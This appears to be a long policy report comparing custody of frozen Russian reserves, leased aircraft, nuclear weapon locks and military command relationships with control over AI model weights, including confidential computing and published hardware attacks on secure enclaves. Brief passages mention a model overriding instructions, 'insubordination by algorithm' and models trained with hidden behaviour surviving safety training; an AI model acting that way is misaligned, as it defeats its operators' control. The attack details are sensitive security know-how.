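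The EU froze the reserves of Russia's central bank by forbidding transactions with them, so Euroclear could no longer carry out the bank's orders. The bank still owns the assets but cannot sell, move or spend them. Confiscation would go further and give them to somebody else. The EU has not confiscated the capital, but it has taken most of the extra profit the capital produces, as Berliner Zeitung's *Streit um 200 Milliarden Euro* (2026) points out.

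The profit is a side effect of the freeze. When a bond pays interest or matures, the money goes to Euroclear, which cannot pass it on. The payments build up on Euroclear's balance sheet, and it reinvests them (Euroclear 2025). If a €100 million bond matures, for example, Euroclear owes the central bank €100 million and invests the cash. At 3%, it earns €3 million in a year but still owes the central bank only €100 million. In the EU's view, the €3 million never belonged to Russia, because Euroclear had no duty to pay interest on the cash.

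Euroclear's interest on the Russian assets rose from €821 million in 2022 to a peak of €6.9 billion in 2024, then fell to €5 billion in 2025 and €3.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Interfax's *Доходы Euroclear от замороженных активов РФ за девять месяцев сократились на 6%* (2026). The total for the whole period is about €20.7 billion. Since July 2024, Euroclear has had to hand most of the profit to the EU for Ukraine, and The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) puts the payments so far at €8 billion.

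Belga News Agency's *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark* (2026) reports that the assets earned €1.13 billion in one quarter in early 2026. Of this, €744 million went to the EU, Belgium took €270 million in tax, and Euroclear set aside €65 million. In terms of Honoré's incidents of ownership, Russia's central bank still has the capital on paper, while the income now goes to others.

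### The decisions of December 2025

Until December 2025 the EU had to renew the freeze every six months by unanimous vote, so Hungary or Slovakia could have ended it by refusing. A regulation of 12 December blocked about €210 billion until a qualified majority of member states, at least 15 of the 27, votes to lift the block. A single government can no longer end the freeze, but a large enough minority can now keep it in place. The Insider's *Russia’s central bank files lawsuit in Luxembourg* (2026) quotes the regulation's economic condition, which is that the freeze should last while giving Russia the money would threaten "serious economic difficulties" in the EU.

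The European Commission, the EU's executive, also wanted to lend the cash to Ukraine. Euroclear would have passed it to the EU in return for a promise of repayment, and Russia's claim would have stayed on Euroclear's books. Belgium objected, and on 18 December it persuaded the other governments to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms frozen Russian assets still on the agenda* (2026). The EU approved the loan in April 2026, and Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia opted out of the cost.

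Belgium feared that Russia would win compensation that Euroclear could not pay. At the end of June 2026, Euroclear Bank had €202 billion of sanctioned Russian assets on a balance sheet of €241 billion, while the group's core capital was around €9.2 billion, according to Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026). If the EU spent the money and a court that Euroclear had to obey then ordered repayment, the bill would be about 22 times that capital. Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026) reports that Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned in November 2026 that the shareholders, who include the Belgian state, would have to help first, so Belgian taxpayers might end up paying.

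### Russia wins in Moscow

Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in a Moscow court in December 2025 for 18.2 trillion roubles, about $232 billion. The court heard the case behind closed doors and on 15 May 2026 awarded the bank damages in seven currencies worth about €200.1 billion. Euroclear lost an appeal in July and another on 22 October, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Eingefrorene Reserven* (2026).

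The central bank now has a judgment for nearly everything it lost but little to collect it from. Kommersant's *Euroclear подал в Арбитражный суд Москвы две жалобы по иску ЦБ* (2026) explains that Euroclear may not have enough assets in Russia to satisfy all its creditors there, and that few other countries will enforce a Russian ruling. The Moscow Times' *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU’s Indefinite Asset Freeze in European Court* (2026) reports that lawyers have named China, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan as places where Russia might try to enforce the judgment. The EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, has said that depositories can make up for seizures in Russia out of the blocked assets, so any money Russia seizes from Euroclear may in effect be the central bank's own.

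Belgian media reported in June that Euroclear was suing Russia's central bank in Belgium, its home country, to block the Moscow ruling, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, Euroclear booked €233 million in direct costs from Russian sanctions and countermeasures, of which €162 million was provision for claims in Russian courts. That is about 6% of what it earned on the Russian assets in the same period.

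The more serious challenge is in Luxembourg, where the EU's General Court has power over the EU's own measures. The central bank filed a case there on 27 February 2026, arguing that the December regulation breaches its property rights and its immunity as a state body, and that EU governments needed unanimity to adopt it. TASS's *Bank of Russia challenges regulation that blocks transfer of assets* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, reports a further complaint, that the regulation stops anyone enforcing a court decision or arbitration award against the frozen assets. The case was still pending in October, when the court let 12 member states and the Commission take part, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026).

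European governments were still arguing about the capital in late 2026. Campaigners proposed moving it from Euroclear to another European custodian that could make it available to Ukraine. On 18 November the Commission proposed lending Ukraine a further €45 billion. Ukraine would repay the loan only once Russia paid for war damage, according to The Irish Times' *Von der Leyen confident all EU members will back €45bn loan* (2026). If Russia never pays, the EU reserves the right to use the frozen assets, according to a report on the Armenian site mitk.am (2026). On 19 November a Euroclear director told the European Parliament that nobody had explained how EU states would absorb the risk of moving the capital, The Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (2026) reports. At a summit on 26 November, 24 governments backed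 the loan and agreed to return to it in December, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *24 країни ЄС підтримали пропозицію щодо додаткового кредиту Україні на EUR45 млрд*.

### Why the holder wins the use

In each dispute, the party with custody, or the government above it, had the benefit of the property from the first weeks. The government mattered more than the immediate holder. Euroclear did not choose to freeze its client's money, and the London judgment rested on the finding that the Russian state, not the airlines, had caused the loss. An owner who trusts the firm holding its property therefore also has to consider what that firm's government might order.

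An owner who loses possession keeps a claim, but the claim is worth money only where a willing court can reach somebody's assets. The aircraft lessors could sue their insurers in London, so most of their compensation did not depend on Russia. Russia's central bank has a willing court in Moscow, but that court can seize almost nothing, and the assets are all in a jurisdiction whose courts have yet to rule in the bank's favour. In Sri Lanka, the Irish lessor briefly had a court and a plane in the same city. The lessors' success owes a lot to the insurance they had bought in advance, which shifted the loss to the insurers but did not get the planes back.

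It is less clear that the holder's gain decays without the owner's cooperation. The gain from the aircraft does, though slowly, because they need parts, software and certificates from a network that the owners' side controls. But Euroclear needs nothing from Moscow to earn interest on the reserves, and its income has fallen because interest rates fell.

Euroclear needs the trust of its other clients, and its managers warn that investors have begun to doubt Europe's respect for property. Its accounts show little sign so far that clients are withdrawing assets. In the first half of 2026, income from its ordinary business rose by 8%, and it held more than €45 trillion of clients' assets. Euroclear has an interest in stressing the danger, but its warning is mainly about confiscation, which has not yet happened, so the accounts don't disprove it.

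### How far the comparison carries over to weights

| | Leased aircraft | Frozen reserves | Model weights in a foreign data centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the owner lose the use? | Yes, there is only one of each plane | Yes, a frozen balance cannot be spent elsewhere | No, the developer keeps its own copies |
| What does the holder need from outside? | Parts, certificates, technical support | Very little | Chips, power and engineers; nothing for the file itself |
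| Can the holder sell? | Hardly, outside countries that ignore the owner's title | The EU could spend the cash, at the risk of having to repay | Yes, repeatedly, though mostly to buyers who can hide it |
| Can the owner disable it from a distance? | No, but it can make foreign flights risky | No, and the holder has locked the owner out | Only while it can still log in, or if it kept a key |

The London judge treated the planes as lost because the lessors no longer possessed them. If a foreign government seized a developer's weights by copying them, the developer would still have the original but would lose exclusive possession of the model. That is a different kind of damage, and probably harder to insure under a policy written for planes or ships. Servers are much more like the aircraft. If a government seizes a company's racks of chips, the company can't use them elsewhere and could make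 the same sort of claim that AerCap did.

Chips and model weights also differ in upkeep. Seized chips, like seized planes, eventually need replacements from abroad, while a seized file of weights loses value only as better models appear. That can happen much faster than a plane ages.

A plane is also easy to recognise, because it has a serial number and a register entry and lands at airports. If an airline tries to sell it, a careful buyer will check who owns it. Someone who steals an AI model can sell copies to ten buyers and still keep it. Some honest companies would refuse to buy one, and the developer might recognise its model from its answers, but there is little chance of detecting a buyer who runs the model privately.

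The closest AI counterpart to Russia's central bank is a customer of a closed model, because both can be cut off remotely. Staff in Brussels froze the reserves without entering Russia by no longer carrying out the bank's instructions, much as Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for customers abroad. An agriculture ministry that uses a model through an API is in the same position, except that it has no balance to reclaim if the service ever resumes.

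A developer with weights in a foreign data centre is in the lessors' position, except that it can act faster. Russia took two weeks after the invasion to ban the return of the planes, and in that time a lessor could do little about a jet parked in Moscow. A developer with a working login could delete its weights in minutes. A host government that wanted the model would therefore have to cut off the developer's access first, or order the data centre's staff to make a copy. After that, the developer could make the weights useless only if it had prepared in advance, for example by encrypting them and keeping the key in its home country.

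## Can encryption let someone hold a model without being able to use it?

Ordinary encryption protects a file of weights in storage, but a chip needs the decrypted weights to run the model. A developer that sends the key to a foreign data centre has therefore in effect handed over the model. Confidential computing lets a chip decrypt the weights while keeping the people who have the chip from reading them. It protects well against a host that only uses software to look inside its own servers, but much less well against one that is willing to tamper with the hardware.

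### How the weights get onto the machine

Suppose a developer in California wants a host in Lyon to run its model for the agriculture ministry, without letting the host copy it.

1. The developer encrypts the weights, keeps the key on its own server and sends the encrypted file to Lyon. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* recommends encrypting and signing the whole package before publishing it, which leaves the model inert until it reaches a machine that passes the checks.
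2. The host starts a protected area on one of its processors, which engineers call a trusted execution environment or secure enclave. The processor encrypts the area's memory and keeps the host's own software out.
3. The processor computes a fingerprint of the code in the protected area, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character. It signs a statement of the fingerprint with a secret key that the chip's maker vouches for. Engineers call this signed statement an attestation.
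4. The developer's key server checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker and that the fingerprint matches software the developer has approved. If so, it sends the key in a form that only this protected area can open.
5. The software inside decrypts the weights, loads them into the protected memory of the AI chips and starts answering the ministry's questions.

An attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is safe. If the approved software had a command for exporting the weights, the host could use it and every check would still pass.

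Early protected areas had little memory and needed specially written programs, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Newer ones, called confidential virtual machines, protect an entire simulated computer, so they can run ordinary software. Google, Microsoft and Tencent rent them out.

Customers can use the same checks to protect their data. Google Cloud offers software that encrypts a customer's prompt so that only a server with a valid attestation can read it. Red Hat argues that attestation has to be mutual when one party supplies a private model and another supplies private data.

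Some cryptographic methods don't require trusting a chip, but they are very slow. MIRI notes that proving mathematically that an answer came from a particular model slows the model down by several orders of magnitude. With a thousandfold slowdown, a two-second answer would take more than half an hour.

### Who can stop whom

| Party | Can do alone | Cannot do alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Refuse the key the next time the model starts; change which software it approves | Run the copy in Lyon without the host's machines |
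| Host | Cut the power, block the network or delete the encrypted file | Read the weights, or substitute its own software and still get the key |
| Chip maker | Stop vouching for a processor, or vouch for one falsely | Obtain the weights without help from someone with the file |
| Ministry | Withhold its data from a machine that fails the checks | Keep the service going if the developer or the host withdraws |

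Neither the developer nor the host can use the copy in Lyon without the other, so each has a veto over it. The host has custody of the machines and the encrypted model file, but cannot read the model on its own.

The developer's veto is weaker once the model is running, because a running copy no longer needs the key. A host that turned hostile could leave the machines on and keep using the model. The developer can prevent this by making the software request permission every hour and stop if it gets no answer. But then a broken cable, or a government order to the developer, would also stop the ministry's subsidy checks within the hour. Los Alamos could not renew permission this way, because its classified network has no outside connection.

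The chip maker matters because its signature is the key server's only basis for accepting the machine in Lyon. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out that protected areas separate the party that runs a chip, such as Microsoft, the party that secures it, such as Intel, and the party that controls the data. If someone stole the maker's signing keys, or a government ordered the maker to sign a false statement, the key server could release the weights to an unprotected machine. The maker can also withdraw its certificate for a processor, and a key server that checks certificates would then refuse that processor.

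Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes the Canadian developer's service for running models in confidential virtual machines on Intel or AMD processors. Intel's attestation service checks these machines. Cohere calls the attestation service independent, and it is independent of both Cohere and the cloud operator, but on an Intel processor, Intel both makes the chip and judges its attestation. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so this arrangement could give Washington some influence over servers it can't reach.

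### Splitting the key

A developer can also split the key so that nobody can unlock the model alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, recommends that developers limit how many people can access model weights on their own. Splitting the key is one way to reduce that number to zero.

Suppose the key is 4271. A program picks a random number, 8390, for the developer and gives 5881 to the ministry. The two numbers add up to 14271, and dropping the leading 1 gives the key. The ministry can't learn anything about the key from its number alone, because any key is possible depending on the developer's number. The model can start only if both parties contribute their numbers.

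In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several parties so that only some of them are needed to recover it. Suppose the key is 7, and a program draws a straight line that has a height of 7 at position 0 and climbs by 5 at each step. Three parties each receive one point on the line, with heights of 12, 17 and 22 at positions 1, 2 and 3. Any two of them can redraw the line and find its height at position 0, which is the key. One point alone isn't enough, because lines starting from any height can pass through it. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

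The developer decides who has a veto by choosing how many key shares are needed to decrypt the model. If decryption requires both of two shares, each holder can block it. If it requires any two of three, no single holder can block it, and the model can still be decrypted if one share is lost. The shares should be combined only inside a protected area, after each holder's server has checked the attestation. Otherwise, whoever combined them could keep the key and decrypt the model again without the holders' approval.

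### What companies had built by 2026

In June 2025 Anthropic released *Confidential Inference Systems*, a design for models like its own, written with the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. Irregular says the aims are to protect model weights and the privacy of users' data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the work as a set of tools for securing its own weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* is a research paper, so it isn't evidence that customers' copies of Claude run this way.

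*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* predicts that such systems will become the default for AI services. A provider that cannot read its users' questions cannot hand them over under a subpoena, and anyone trying to steal the weights has to break the same protection that covers the questions. The essay also calls the approach an important step towards SL5, the highest of the security levels for model weights, meant to withstand the most capable states.

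Chip makers have extended the protected area to larger groups of chips. Nvidia announced its Vera Rubin NVL72 in January 2026, and VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to protect a whole rack, with encrypted connections between 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. A rack of that size has room for a very large model. Nvidia says its manufacturing partners are now shipping Vera Rubin systems. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* also advertises a version for developers of leading models who want to run them on other companies' infrastructure.

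The protection does not yet cover every kind of data centre. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that it ends at the edge of the rack, so data passing between racks travels without it. One machine without the feature can break the guarantee for a whole group. They also note that the weights sit unencrypted in the AI chip's memory, because decrypting them at every use would slow the chip too much. The chip controls which software may read that memory, but someone who can probe the hardware directly may get around those controls.

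Estimates of the slowdown vary. Nvidia, which sells the chips, claims up to 98% of unprotected performance. Jain and colleagues cite earlier measurements that put the added delay at roughly 10 to 20%, and say this is partly why most models run without the protection. At Nvidia's figure, a service with 40,000 chips would need about 800 more to make up the loss. If a 20% delay cut each chip's output in proportion, the service would need 8,000 more.

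### Scrambling the weights in memory

CloakLM, Jain and colleagues' software, needs no special hardware. It shuffles the model's layers before loading them and scatters the pieces around the chip's memory, so a thief who copies the memory gets fragments without the map for reassembling them. It also fills the connection between the server's main processor and the AI chip with meaningless traffic, which slows copying.

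Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using a known method of copying an AI chip's memory. They rebuilt models of up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time with it. CloakLM's extra traffic raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

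The researchers also simulated an attack that records traffic on its way to the chip. The target was a small program that sorts images into two classes, and the stolen copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing. This is weaker evidence than the memory test because the program was tiny and they did not have the recording hardware.

CloakLM had no measurable effect on the speed of answers. Reshuffling the memory took about a second and a half per chip, and the extra traffic made models slower to load, by about nine seconds for the smallest. The protection depends on a trustworthy operating system and hypervisor, the software with which a host divides its machines among customers. A host that controls the hypervisor could find the map, so CloakLM protects a developer more from the host's other customers and from intruders at the data centre than from the host itself.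 Jain and colleagues say that they aim to make theft harder, not impossible, and that anyone with unrestricted physical control of a device can always recover some data.

### The hardware attacks of autumn 2025

In autumn 2025, academics published three attacks on protected areas, all of which need physical access to the server.

| Attack | Researchers | Cost of equipment | What it defeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
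| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | Under €50 | Intel and AMD protections on servers with DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | About $1,000 | Intel's older protected areas on DDR4 servers |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the firm van Schaik | Under $1,000 | Current Intel and AMD protections on newer DDR5 servers, and Nvidia's checks that depend on them |

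The Hacker News (2025) compares the costs of the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks, and SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that TEE.fail matters more because it works on the latest server memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such attacks at around $170,000, but finds that hobbyists can afford suitable equipment.

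The attacks did the most serious damage to attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date, which let them produce a valid attestation for a machine with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's checks with an attestation from another computer while running AI software without protection. A developer's key server that relied on such an attestation would send its key to a machine whose operator could read everything. None of the three teams took a leading model's weights, and The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

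The makers replied that they had never promised protection against physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. Responding earlier to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel declined to add an entry to the public catalogue of security flaws. It told those who rely on attestations to find out how well the servers behind them are physically protected, but pointed to a setting on its newer processors that helps against Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel indicated it could not repair existing processors with an update. They also recommend software countermeasures, which are likely to be expensive.

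Some operators responded by checking where a server is, or by accepting only particular processors known to be in secure buildings. Those checks help against a stranger who sets up a fake server in a garage, but they help less against the host itself. KU Leuven lists maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server, and says its attack would leave no trace. A government that took over a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Lyon would have full physical access to the servers.

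Confidential computing gives a developer good protection from a curious administrator or a hacker who breaks in over the network. It would probably only delay a host with time, skilled engineers and no fear of a lawsuit. That delay may still be very valuable, since a stolen model becomes outdated.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has relied on locks of this kind for its nuclear weapons in Europe since the 1960s. It began placing nuclear weapons with allied forces in the late 1950s. Members of Congress who toured the bases in 1960 found American bombs on allied aircraft, in some cases guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks, called permissive action links, for the weapons in Europe. They prevent a weapon from arming until someone enters a code, and later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

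By outside estimates, the United States still keeps about 100 nuclear bombs in Europe, at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. In a war, some allied pilots would drop them, but only if their government agreed to fly and Washington released the code. Custody is less one-sided than in Lyon because American troops guard the bombs, though the host country can still disrupt a base. After a failed coup in July 2016, the Turkish authorities cut outside power for about a week to Incirlik air base, where the United States kept an estimated 50 bombs, and the base had to run on generators.

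When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine was left with custody of nuclear weapons, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, for long-range missiles and bombers, and several thousand shorter-range weapons that went to Russia by May 1992. Under a December 1991 agreement, Russia's president was to decide on any use with the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. That gave Kyiv a veto on paper, but no means of launching the weapons itself.

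Ukraine took over the administration of the rocket troops on its soil in 1992, and in July 1993 its parliament claimed ownership of the nuclear weapons there. Mariana Budjeryn's *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) describes how Ukraine claimed them as an inheritance from the Soviet Union while promising to give them up. Ownership mattered partly because the uranium in the warheads was valuable. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to transfer the warheads in return for security assurances and fuel for its nuclear power stations, and the last warheads left by June 1996.

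Historians disagree about how long the locks would have kept Ukraine from using the weapons. An often-cited estimate is that Ukraine could have gained operational control in 12 to 18 months. Those who think it could have done so point out that Ukrainian firms had designed and built some of the missiles and their control systems. Sceptics reply that even after getting past the codes, Ukraine would have needed its own command system and new targets for missiles built to reach America, and that it had no factory for replacing ageing warheads. The cruise missiles on its bombers might have been easier to convert. The argument is hard to settle because Ukraine never openly tried to break the locks and much about the Soviet designs remains secret.

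Encrypted weights differ from a locked warhead in two ways. A capable state that never found the warhead's code could still build its plutonium or enriched uranium into a new weapon, whereas an encrypted file is useless without its key. But a state that did get the key would have the complete model at once, without having to replace parts or aim it at a target.

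## What do military command relationships add?

Armed forces have long had written rules for dividing up command of a unit. For example, the allied pilots who might drop American bombs serve in and are paid by their own country's air force and answer to their country's courts, but in a war they could fly missions set by a NATO commander from another country. The rules are more exact than the everyday idea of operational control because they specify what each superior may order and which powers the unit's parent service keeps.

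### Five relationships over one battalion

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), orders for US military operations go from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the combatant commanders, who are each responsible for a region such as Europe or a function such as transport. The Army, Navy and Air Force departments recruit, train and equip the troops, but do not direct them in war.

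Suppose the Army provides an engineer battalion to a task force in Europe led by a Marine general. The combatant commander for Europe has combatant command (COCOM), which covers missions, organisation, joint training and logistics. He gives the general operational control (OPCON) of the battalion. OPCON includes organising and employing forces, assigning tasks and setting objectives, according to the official definition quoted in Joint Staff J7's *JTF C2 and Organization* (2017), a guide for headquarters staff. The general could send the engineers to another valley, give them a new objective or suspend their commander.

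The general might then give a brigade commander tactical control (TACON) of the engineers for one river crossing. The brigade commander can tell them where to go and when, but can't turn them into infantry. Alternatively, the general could leave the engineers under their own commander and order them to support the brigade. The brigade commander would decide which bridges come first, and the engineers' commander would choose the troops and methods.

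The Army keeps administrative control (ADCON) throughout, so it handles the engineers' pay, promotions, equipment and unit training. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines ADCON as authority over "administration and support".

| Relationship | Who can pass it on | What stays behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combatant command | Nobody, though the holder can delegate the lesser powers within it | The services' administrative work, subject to the combatant commander's authority |
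| Operational control | Combatant commanders and commanders below them | Logistics, administration, discipline and unit training, unless the combatant commander delegates them specifically |
| Tactical control | Holders of operational or tactical control | The power to reorganise the unit or change its function, and responsibility for its supplies |
| Support | The superior of both commanders sets it up | The choice of forces and methods, which the supporting commander makes |
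| Administrative control | Commanders within each service | Missions and combat orders |

Three further rules apply to all of these arrangements. Two commanders may not hold the same relationship over the same force at the same time. An order transferring a unit must specify what authority its new commander gains and its old one gives up. Commanders who delegate authority remain responsible for the result. The Joint Chiefs have since split this doctrine into two volumes, so some of the current wording may differ.

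### What nations keep from NATO

NATO uses the term "full command" for complete authority over a unit's operations and administration. It exists only within a country's own forces, so no NATO commander has it over another country's troops. When members assign troops to NATO, they hand over operational command or operational control, both of which NATO defines more narrowly. Governments can still attach conditions to how their troops are used or bring them home.

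In June 1999 Russian troops reached the airport at Pristina in Kosovo before NATO troops. General Wesley Clark, the American who was NATO's supreme commander in Europe, ordered the British general Mike Jackson to block the runways. Jackson refused and appealed to London, which backed him, and Washington did not insist. Clark could give Jackson missions, but the British government had kept a veto.

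### South Korean troops in wartime

South Korea put its forces under the operational control of the US-led United Nations Command during the Korean War. In 1978, that control passed to the Combined Forces Command, a joint Korean and American headquarters. The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry holds 1st evaluation meeting on wartime OPCON transition* reports that Seoul regained peacetime but not wartime control in 1994. According to Voice of America's Korean service, an American four-star general would direct the troops that both countries had assigned to the combined command if war broke out. The general would act under guidance from both governments.

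Operational control has not always guaranteed obedience. In December 1979 the Korean general Roh Tae-woo moved front-line troops to Seoul to support a coup. The troops were under the American general's operational control, but Roh did not ask his permission. The soldiers followed the Korean officers who trained them and could promote or punish them.

In 2014 South Korea and the United States replaced a fixed date for returning wartime control to South Korea with a set of conditions. The Korea Times' *Korea seeks to complete key OPCON verification, set transfer year by Dec* (2026) lists three: South Korea must be able to lead the combined defence, the allies must be able to counter North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles, and the security situation must be stable enough for a transfer. The allies are testing a future combined headquarters under a South Korean general in three stages. It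 passed the first in 2019. They assessed the second during a 2026 exercise, but had not said by late October when they would complete the verification, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul expects substantive progress on OPCON transfer at early 2027 defense talks* (2026).

President Lee Jae Myung's government wants wartime operational control transferred to South Korea by 2028. KBS World's *S. Korea, US to Strengthen Cooperation on OPCON Transfer* reports that General Xavier Brunson, the American commander in Korea, told Congress in spring 2026 that the allies aimed to meet the conditions by early 2029. Brunson later suggested that North Korea's new weapons might require different standards, and Seoul objected. Seoul had hoped to agree on a year for the transfer at the annual meeting of defence ministers, but the meeting slipped to early 2027. Joseph Yun, a former acting US ambassador in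 Seoul, doubted that the transfer would happen under President Trump. He says of the conditions in The Korea Times' *OPCON transfer unlikely during Trump's term, ex-US diplomat says* (2026), "It is never going to be ready".

North Korea's arsenal has grown, so raising the standard may be reasonable. But the side that has control helps judge whether the other is ready for it, so it can delay the transfer without ever refusing it. The two presidents will make the final decision together, so each has a veto.

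By December 2026 officials were informally considering two separate commands, one Korean and one American, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, US float 'parallel' combined command structure after OPCON transition* (2026). The allies had agreed on a similar plan in 2007 and replaced it in 2018. Separate commands would spare American troops from serving under a foreign general, a prospect that observers think partly explains Washington's reluctance.

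### From units to models

Little published work seems to apply these categories to AI. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026), an opinion piece by Cody Nichols, a US Air Force major, comes closest. Nichols argues that officers should treat AI agents as subordinates, not tools, but he does not sort the parties by OPCON, TACON or ADCON. *Agentic Warfare*, from Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the Pentagon, calls for new thinking on command relationships and says doctrine has not caught up. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a Pentagon research centre, calls for a common vocabulary. The map that follows is therefore an attempt to apply old terms to a new case, and no armed force has adopted it.

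Training a model and changing its weights resemble the work of the military services, which organise, train and equip units before a commander receives them. Choosing the model's missions resembles operational control (OPCON), and directing it through one task resembles tactical control (TACON). A company that hosts the model and keeps the software working has something like administrative control (ADCON). If the company also builds tools to meet a headquarters' priorities but chooses its own methods, it is closer to a supporting unit.

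Military command relationships show that operational control (OPCON) can be separate from control over training. A general with OPCON of an engineer unit can give it a new mission but does not automatically control its training. Similarly, a headquarters that can write a model's system prompt can redirect the model without being able to fine-tune it.

The supplier of a closed model also keeps something like full command, since it can withdraw the service. Nobody has an equivalent power over an open-weight model.

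### A fuel planner with four parties

Suppose an army headquarters uses a model to plan fuel deliveries for three brigades. A supplier trained the model and owns the rights to it. A contractor runs it on a military network and connects it to records of trucks, roads and fuel stocks. One operator, a supply sergeant in one of the brigades, asks it for a delivery plan each morning.

| Party | What it does | Nearest military relationship |
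| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier | Trains the model, releases new versions | Organising, training and equipping by a service |
| Contractor | Runs the machines, maintains the data links | Administrative control, or support |
| Headquarters | Assigns the model to fuel planning, sets its limits and permissions | Operational control |
| Operator | Requests and approves one delivery plan | Tactical control |

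If the model's plan lists 16 tankers for a delivery that needs 12, the sergeant can send 12, but her decision covers only that delivery. If the headquarters notices that all three brigades are getting inflated plans, it can change the system prompt to forbid a reserve above 10%, or take the model off fuel planning. The contractor might find that an old road map made journeys look longer than they are, and update it.

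If the model keeps adding tankers despite correct data and clear instructions, the cause is probably in its training. Only someone with the weights and permission to change them can fix that. The contractor has the weights, but the supplier's licence may forbid fine-tuning. The headquarters can therefore assign the model any mission but may still be unable to stop it from requesting too much fuel.

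Suppose the supplier wants to retire that version of the model in the middle of the operation. The Army could not take its engineers back from the Marine general on its own, because moving a unit assigned to a combatant command requires an order from the Secretary of Defense. Whether the supplier can withdraw the model depends on the contract. If the contract doesn't cover retirement, the headquarters faces the same question of residual control as the hospital in the earlier example. AI contracts would benefit from the military rule that every transfer must specify what each side gains and gives up.

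### No common superior

The Army and the Marine general can disagree about the engineers, but both answer to the Secretary of Defense, who can settle the matter quickly. The supplier's managers answer to its board, so no officer can give orders to both the supplier and the headquarters. If the two disagree, they can negotiate or go to court.

Soldiers also have a different kind of duty from suppliers. An American soldier commits a crime by disobeying a lawful order, and cannot resign immediately. A supplier that stops work may owe damages, and when its contract ends it can usually decline another one. This is partly why the Pentagon's claim to operational control over Claude led to a dispute with a company rather than a court martial.

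The model owes no duty. Its training may lead it to refuse an order, but it does not risk prison by refusing. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Agentic Database and Military Command* uses the phrase "insubordination by algorithm" for an AI system exceeding its commander's intent. The phrase describes the commander's problem well, but insubordination is an offence that a court can punish. Nichols points out that a commander can take a failed agent off a mission, but the agent has no career to end and no guilty mind. He concludes that the commander must bear the whole responsibility.

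Ordinary military doctrine already points that way, since commanders remain responsible for what they delegate. But it assumes that they can find out what they are responsible for. In the fuel case, the headquarters may not know how the supplier trained the model, and the supplier may not know what the headquarters uses it for. In a related complaint, an opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires human involvement in the use of lethal force without explaining how to provide it.

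### One model in two commands

The rule against two commanders holding the same relationship over one force makes sense for engineers, who can build only one bridge at a time. It makes less sense for a model, which can plan fuel for one headquarters and ammunition for another at once, with different instructions for each. The commanders need not be on the same side, since Chinese military researchers and American defence contractors can both get Llama.

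The simplest repair is to apply the rule to each running copy. Each copy in the fuel case would then have one headquarters with OPCON, and nobody would ask who had OPCON of the model in general. That works for missions but not for changes to the weights. If the supplier updates the model for all its customers, every headquarters' subordinate changes slightly on the same day, possibly in the middle of a battle. A headquarters can insist on a fixed version, but then it keeps any flaws in that version.

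Shared weights also make failures harder to contain. A supply sergeant who habitually orders too much fuel affects only one brigade, but a model with the same habit would leave all three brigades short of tankers at once. Nichols makes the same point about agents, and notes that Anthropic once deliberately trained models with hidden behaviour that survived later safety training. He thinks a commander with the weights could at least look for such a flaw and correct it in every copy.

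### Training that stays in the model

Training affects how a model interprets every later order. The same is true of people, as Roh's soldiers showed, but commanders have long experience of what a trained engineer can do, and AI models are less predictable. Nichols cites results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on tasks of different lengths, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a task that takes a person ten seconds.

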